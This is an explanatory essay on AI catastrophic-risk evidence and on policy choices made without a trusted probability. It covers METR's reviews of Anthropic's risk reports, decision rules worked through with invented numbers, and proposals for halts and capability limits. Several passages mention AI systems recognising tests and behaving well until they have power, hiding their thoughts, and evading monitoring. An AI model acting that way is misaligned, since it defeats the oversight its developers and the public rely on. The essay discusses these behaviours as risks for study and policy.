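No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and developers count this in their systems' favour. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR also had other evidence, including tests of what the model could do. A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence on their own, because four such weeks rule out, with 95% confidence, only a weekly chance of catastrophe above 53%. A full year rules out only a weekly chance above about 6%.

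Searching for smaller failures gives more information than waiting for large ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three of its four incidents. After the fourth turned up, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence about how those models behaved in the past, but Anthropic relied on Claude to review the suspicious cases, and its first search had missed an incident.

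Anthropic's own assessment has become less favourable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put it at "low". The company noted, among other limits of its analysis, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

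METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

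A system causes a catastrophe only if it tries to do something catastrophic and succeeds. Two systems can have the same low risk today for opposite reasons:

| | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds if it tries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A today | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| System B today | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| A's more capable successor | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B's equally capable successor | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

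These numbers are invented, but by METR's reasoning, present models are closer to A than to B, because their risk is low mainly due to inability. A clean record from a system that couldn't have succeeded is almost no evidence about whether it would try. If horizons grow tenfold a year, this reassurance may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

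To show that a system of the B kind is safe, developers need evidence about its motives that would still hold in situations it has never met. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied a method for justifying decisions to two cases, an AI coding assistant and the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People could support their claims with direct measurements when uncertainty was low, but had to rely on structural and theoretical arguments when it was extreme. Evaluators of superintelligence therefore end up relying on the same theories that could not supply a probability.

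### Whether the evidence will come in time

Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, thinks people shouldn't count on getting better evidence before they have to decide. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He uses the figure to convey that the most fundamental debates about AI safety are still open, without "claiming precision". He wants a pause now because he believes those debates will stay open until it is too late to change course.

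Irving gives some reasons for expecting danger. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists four skills he thinks would be enough for an AI system to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination among many agents. He argues that companies deliberately train for skills very close to these. But open debates don't by themselves justify his 50% estimate, any more than ignorance of volcanoes justified a 5% estimate for an eruption at Yellowstone. His case for acting early is stronger than his estimate, because it would hold even if the probability were much lower. It requires only a serious risk and good reason to think that the decisive evidence will arrive late.

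The disputes about superintelligence concern how a system would behave once people could no longer stop it, and observing weaker systems can't fully show that. Even people who are very worried about the risks disagree about the basics. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond the reach of present human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

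The opposing view is that AI will stay controllable long enough for people to learn from its mistakes. On this view, weaker systems fail first, in ways people can see and repair, and stopping development would also stop the learning. The economist Joshua Gans argued for years that governments should wait for evidence of real harm and then act firmly. In his earlier economic model, faster adoption was better where regulators could discover harms only through use, and the case for it was stronger where they could reverse the adoption. He and Irving would disagree over that last condition, since nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control.

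The events of 2026 give this view some support. The incidents did little lasting damage compared with a catastrophe, investigators learned a lot from them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But Gans himself concluded that the time for waiting was over. In *It's worse* (Gans, 2026), written after he read the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, he says that the evidence has come much faster than he imagined and that there are no good options for dealing with it.

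Learning from mistakes also takes time and disclosure. The attack happened in July, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such incidents on 30 September. That is quick for a legislature, but horizons grew by perhaps half in the meantime. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about another incident for many months before disclosing it, and until then nobody outside the company could learn from it.

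The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote with the backing of some thirty countries, describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend particular policies. Its description fits both Gans and Irving, who accept that governments must at some point act on incomplete evidence. They disagreed about when, but by the end of August 2026 their views on timing were much closer.

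## How to decide without a trusted probability

Governments can still choose sensibly without a trusted probability, but they need a rule for choosing. The easiest way to compare the rules is with a small example that uses invented numbers.

Suppose a government can choose among three policies. It can let AI companies proceed as they like. It can prepare to stop them by paying for monitoring and safety research and passing a law that lets it halt training at short notice. Or it can restrict the most advanced training now. In the dangerous case, a superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control, and in the benign case it wouldn't. The losses are on a scale where 100 is an existential catastrophe.

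| Policy | Loss in the dangerous case | Loss in the benign case |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare to stop | 40 | 1 |
| Restrict now | 20 | 5 |

Preparing has a small downside even if the danger doesn't exist, and restricting AI has a larger one because it delays the benefits. Neither removes the danger completely, since a halt could come too late and a secret project could evade restrictions.

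### Rules with and without a probability

If p is the probability of the dangerous case, a policy's expected loss is

p × (loss in the dangerous case) + (1 − p) × (loss in the benign case)

The expected loss is 100p for proceeding, 1 + 39p for preparing and 5 + 15p for restricting. Proceeding has the smallest expected loss when p is below 1/61, or about 1.6%. Preparing is best from there up to 1/6, or about 16.7%, and restricting is best above that. Two ministers who put the danger at 3% and 15% would therefore both choose to prepare.

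The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule, minimax, that needs no probability. The government picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100, 40 and 20, so it restricts.

Leonard Savage suggested a variant in 1951 that uses regret, the gap between a policy's loss and the smallest loss available in the same case. In the dangerous case the regrets are 80 for proceeding, 20 for preparing and 0 for restricting. In the benign case they are 0, 1 and 5. Restricting has the smallest maximum regret, 5, so the government restricts under this rule too.

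Both rules would lead the government to restrict even if the dangerous case had a one in a billion chance, which is hard to defend. Minimax regret also has the odd flaw that adding a policy the government would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose a fourth policy, subsidising a race to superintelligence, would lose 200 in the dangerous case and gain 50 in the benign one. Its maximum regret is 180, so the government would not choose it. But its gain in the benign case raises the maximum regret of restricting to 55 and that of preparing to only 51, so the government would now prepare instead of restricting.

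### When the probability is a range

A range of probabilities is a middle option between a single probability and none at all. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, gave the classic reason for using a range. He described an urn of 90 balls, with 30 red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. He asked people whether they would rather win $100 for drawing a red ball or for drawing a black one, and many chose red. He then asked whether they would rather win on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and many of the same people chose "black or yellow".

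Choosing red makes sense only if the probability of black is below 1/3. Choosing "black or yellow" makes sense only if the probability of yellow is below 1/3, which puts black above 1/3. No single probability for black fits both choices, so they break Savage's consistency rules. Ellsberg reported that Savage had answered this way and wanted to stand by his answers.

People who choose like this prefer odds they know. An imprecise probability represents what they know as a range, which for a black ball runs from 0 to 2/3. In the policy example, suppose officials can agree only that the probability of danger is between 0.4% and 12%. They can calculate each policy's expected loss at both ends of that range and compare it with the expected loss of the best policy at the same probability.

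| Policy | Expected loss at 0.4% | Expected loss at 12% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Prepare to stop | 1.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Restrict now | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Preparing is never far from the best choice, so it has the smallest worst-case regret by a wide margin. A rough range can be enough to make this choice, because officials could raise its top from 12% to about 36% before restricting had the smaller worst-case regret.

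The losses need as much scrutiny as the probability. Someone who cares about future generations might multiply every loss in the dangerous case by ten. Restricting then has the smallest expected loss once the probability reaches about 2%, and the smallest worst-case regret over the range of 0.4% to 12%. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might instead raise the loss from a needless restriction from 5 to 25. Restricting would then have a smaller expected loss than preparing only if the probability were above 54%. Jones's model of growth and extinction was just as sensitive to how people value extra consumption and longer lives.

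Critics of imprecise probabilities object that a range often leaves the choice open. At every probability from 0.4% to 12%, preparing has a lower expected loss than restricting, so the officials can rule out restricting. But preparing has a lower expected loss than proceeding only if the probability is above 1.6%. The officials couldn't choose between those two from the range alone, so they needed worst-case regret as an extra rule.

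The philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010 that using a range of probabilities can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. A person is offered two bets, one after the other. One loses $10 if a certain claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. Yet someone whose probability for the claim is a range from 10% to 80% could refuse each bet, because each has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range. A government that considers AI policies one at a time could similarly turn down two measures that would clearly be worth having together.

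### Testing policies against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who wrote about deep uncertainty in 2003, developed a method called robust decision making. They ask in which futures a policy would fail, rather than which future is most likely.

1. Officials and analysts propose several policies and agree on what would count as failure.
2. The analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures that differ in every uncertain quantity.
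3. They search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions and run the simulations again.

In the 2000s RAND tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in southern California and wanted to know how climate change might affect its long-term water plan. In the simulations, the plan became very expensive if three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, less of it soaked into the groundwater, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency could then judge whether that combination was plausible enough to worry about, and compare its plan with versions that saved more water immediately or added supplies if shortages appeared.

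The same steps apply to the policy example. Suppose a policy fails if its expected loss is more than 4 points above the lowest available. Proceeding fails if the probability of danger is above 8.2%, preparing fails if it is above 33%, and restricting fails if it is below 1.2%. Officials have to ask how seriously to take each of those ranges, but they don't have to name a probability. They could also revise the policies, for example by preparing now and agreeing to restrict automatically if certain warning signs appear. That would work only if the signs appeared in time, which Geoffrey Irving doubts.

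The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked in 2022 whether analysts who use this method assume probabilities without noticing. If analysts prefer a policy that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures to one that succeeds in 600, they seem to assume that the futures are about equally likely. This is a real problem, because they could make a policy look better by simulating more of the futures in which it works. Mogensen and Thorstad looked to voting theory for another way to justify this preference, with possible futures in place of voters.

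A bigger obstacle for superintelligence is the lack of a reliable model. The water agency had a working model of its rainfall, groundwater and demand. Economists can simulate growth with models such as GATE, but nobody has a model that can show whether a particular monitoring law would keep a superintelligence under control. Simulating that would mostly reproduce the analysts' assumptions. The method can still help them identify which assumptions a policy depends on.

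### Scenarios and vivid stories

Scenario planners describe a few possible futures in detail, usually without assigning them probabilities. The oil company Shell made the approach famous in the early 1970s, when its planners had managers think through a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. A good set of scenarios covers very different outcomes, so an organisation can ask how its plans would fare in each and what early signs would distinguish them.

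The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios for advanced AI that differ in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control the most advanced development. In one, the Plateau, models in 2026 still do poorly on basic reasoning tasks and a shortage of data limits progress. That has not happened, so readers can already give the Plateau much less weight relative to the other four, a comparison that a single story would not allow.

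*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, is close to a single story. Published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, it describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. It then splits into two endings, one with human extinction and the other with an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including US vice president J. D. Vance. The team considered 2027 a plausible year for such events, but none of them gave it as their median forecast.

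In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that AI 2027 describes one conceivable future among many, with no estimate of how likely the others are. He compares the scenario to the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda as an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail made the description more convincing even though it made it less probable.

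The effect grows with the length of the story. If a story contains 20 events and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has only a 12% chance of coming true, though a reader who finds every step believable may think it much more likely. Marcus's objection is a reason not to treat *AI 2027* as a forecast, but it doesn't settle how dangerous superintelligence is, since many other stories could also end in extinction.

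### Precaution and what it costs

The precautionary principle is an older approach to deciding with poor evidence. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't specify how much officials should do. Stronger versions require anyone starting a new activity to show first that it is safe.

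The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself, because precautions create risks too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects may let patients die of the disease. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. People miss this because they focus on one danger and ignore the other.

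A halt to AI development has the same problem. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects far fewer deaths from infectious diseases such as malaria if AI progress is rapid, so restricting AI that turned out to be harmless could lead to more deaths.

Sunstein still accepted that when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, a government may reasonably guard against the worst case, provided it also weighs the downsides of doing so. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave stricter conditions, which he took from John Rawls. He considered minimax reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

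Superintelligence arguably meets the conditions about probability and disaster, but the condition about gains is much more doubtful. A healthy, comfortable person might be content with the world as it is, but someone with an incurable disease would have a lot to lose from waiting. A five-year delay is easier to justify on these grounds than a permanent ban, because it postpones most of the gains without giving them up.

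### Tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if they think his existence unlikely, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. Critics of AI safety sometimes say that it relies on the same trick. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth could still support 10¹⁶ human lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. With stakes this large, even a tiny probability would justify almost any sacrifice.

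Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager that an imam could argue the same way. Like Hansson's test of alternative effects, this reply works against arguments that rest on very small probabilities of doom. If someone claims a one-in-a-trillion chance that building superintelligence dooms humanity, someone else can claim the same chance that failing to build it does.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777, the naturalist Georges-Louis Buffon suggested treating anything with a probability below one in 10,000 as impossible, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. But whether a risk can be ignored then depends on how someone divides it up. A daily risk of one in 20,000 falls below Buffon's limit, yet it adds up to about 17% over ten years.

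None of this applies to someone who puts the risk from AI at 5%. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and in the policy example preparing is worthwhile at a probability of 1.6% or more, even if future generations aren't counted. The comparison with Pascal is fair only when someone argues that the stakes are so high that the probability doesn't matter. It doesn't become fair because one researcher may have only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. A voter also has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but that doesn't make the result improbable or unimportant.

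People who agree on a policy's near-term effects may still be unable to foresee most of its consequences. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman gave the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. Sparing her seems good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

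Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that cases like this are less troubling than they look. The bandit had no more reason to expect that the woman's descendants would include a tyrant than that they would include someone who would prevent one, so the unknown effects cancel out. Greaves thought cases with real but conflicting reasons on each side were harder, and called this complex cluelessness. For example, mosquito nets save children's lives but also affect the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments that this effect is good and that it is bad.

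Slowing AI down looks like one of the harder cases. It would give researchers more time to learn how to control powerful systems, but it could also help a less careful country catch up, and it would leave people without AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. These reasons don't cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them precisely. One option is to choose a policy that does well enough across many futures, a rule that Mogensen and Thorstad examined. Another is to prefer policies that people can reverse, since later generations will know more. Extinction is the least reversible outcome, though someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might not agree that preventing it is good.

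### What probability each proposal needs

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives another reason not to base policy on cost-benefit calculations about AI risk, which is that nobody knows whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might prevent a catastrophe, or it might create a single point of failure, as when worms spread through the world's computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows.

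They recommend resilience, acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Many of the measures they list would help whether or not superintelligence is coming, including early warning systems, compulsory accident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty, for instance by funding research on how attackers actually use AI. Even a very low probability of catastrophe would justify these measures, because they cost little and many would be worth the money just for the ordinary harms they prevent.

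Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously support some riskier measures, including the open release of powerful models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Supporting such measures requires a judgement about probability, regardless of who has to prove their case. For example, if open release reduced the loss by 0.5 points in the benign case and increased it by 20 in the dangerous one, it would be worth doing only if the probability of the dangerous case were below about 2.4%.

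Resilience also depends on people surviving the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to discover badly behaved systems long before giving them any power. A company would soon recall a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. But a system that recognises tests might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

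Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose the opposite in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

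Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would delay benefits, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They still call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. On the invented figures, a 10% danger makes restricting better than proceeding, with an expected loss of 6.5 rather than 10, but preparing is better than both, at 4.9. A 10% danger is therefore a reason not to carry on as before, but it does not by itself justify a halt.

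MIRI would answer that preparation won't work, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If preparing reduced the loss in the dangerous case only from 100 to 80, restricting would become the best policy once the probability of danger reached about 6%, so a 10% probability would justify it. Supporters and opponents of a halt can therefore agree on the probability of danger but disagree about how much can be done without stopping.

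They also disagree about whether a halt would last. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so even a global agreement may only delay it. They think joint American and Chinese safety research could succeed where treaties fail, since whoever built superintelligence first would then know more about aligning it.

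*AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a successor to *AI 2027*, describes what its authors recommend, not what they predict. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reports that the plan includes a temporary pause in frontier research and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said its members are "not exactly de-growthers". A ten-year delay gives up less than one lasting several decades, so a lower probability of danger would justify it.

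Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He believes that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He once put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a fair criticism of a single p(doom), and it is why the policy example has a different loss for each policy. Choosing between policies still requires an estimate of how much each would help.

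OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, is meant to make the amount of caution depend on the evidence. Signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

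This resembles preparing to stop, which has the smallest expected loss starting at a probability of 1.6%. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If there were only a one in four chance that companies would respect the limits, and they would otherwise proceed as before, the expected loss in the dangerous case would rise from 40 to 85. Restricting would then become the better policy at a probability of about 7% instead of 16.7%. People who prefer limits to a halt therefore have a strong reason to make the limits enforceable.

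### How to measure a limit

A limit also needs something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the actual tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then

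log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when it falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at that level gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about one half.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on computing power because it also captures improvements in efficiency. But companies can't compare their raw figures. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well,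 each with a total score of 70. The one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 125 averages 0.56. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a fixed limit than they were. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right, because companies could divide by the number of words or characters instead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised more serious problems. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had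 a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track the share of model development done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

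Using several measures makes a limit harder to evade but also harder to agree on, because companies could dispute how much weight each should have. It also doesn't settle what would count as adequate proof of safety. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after reaching a limit, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a government would have to either halt companies indefinitely at the first limit or accept weak evidence and, in practice, let them proceed.
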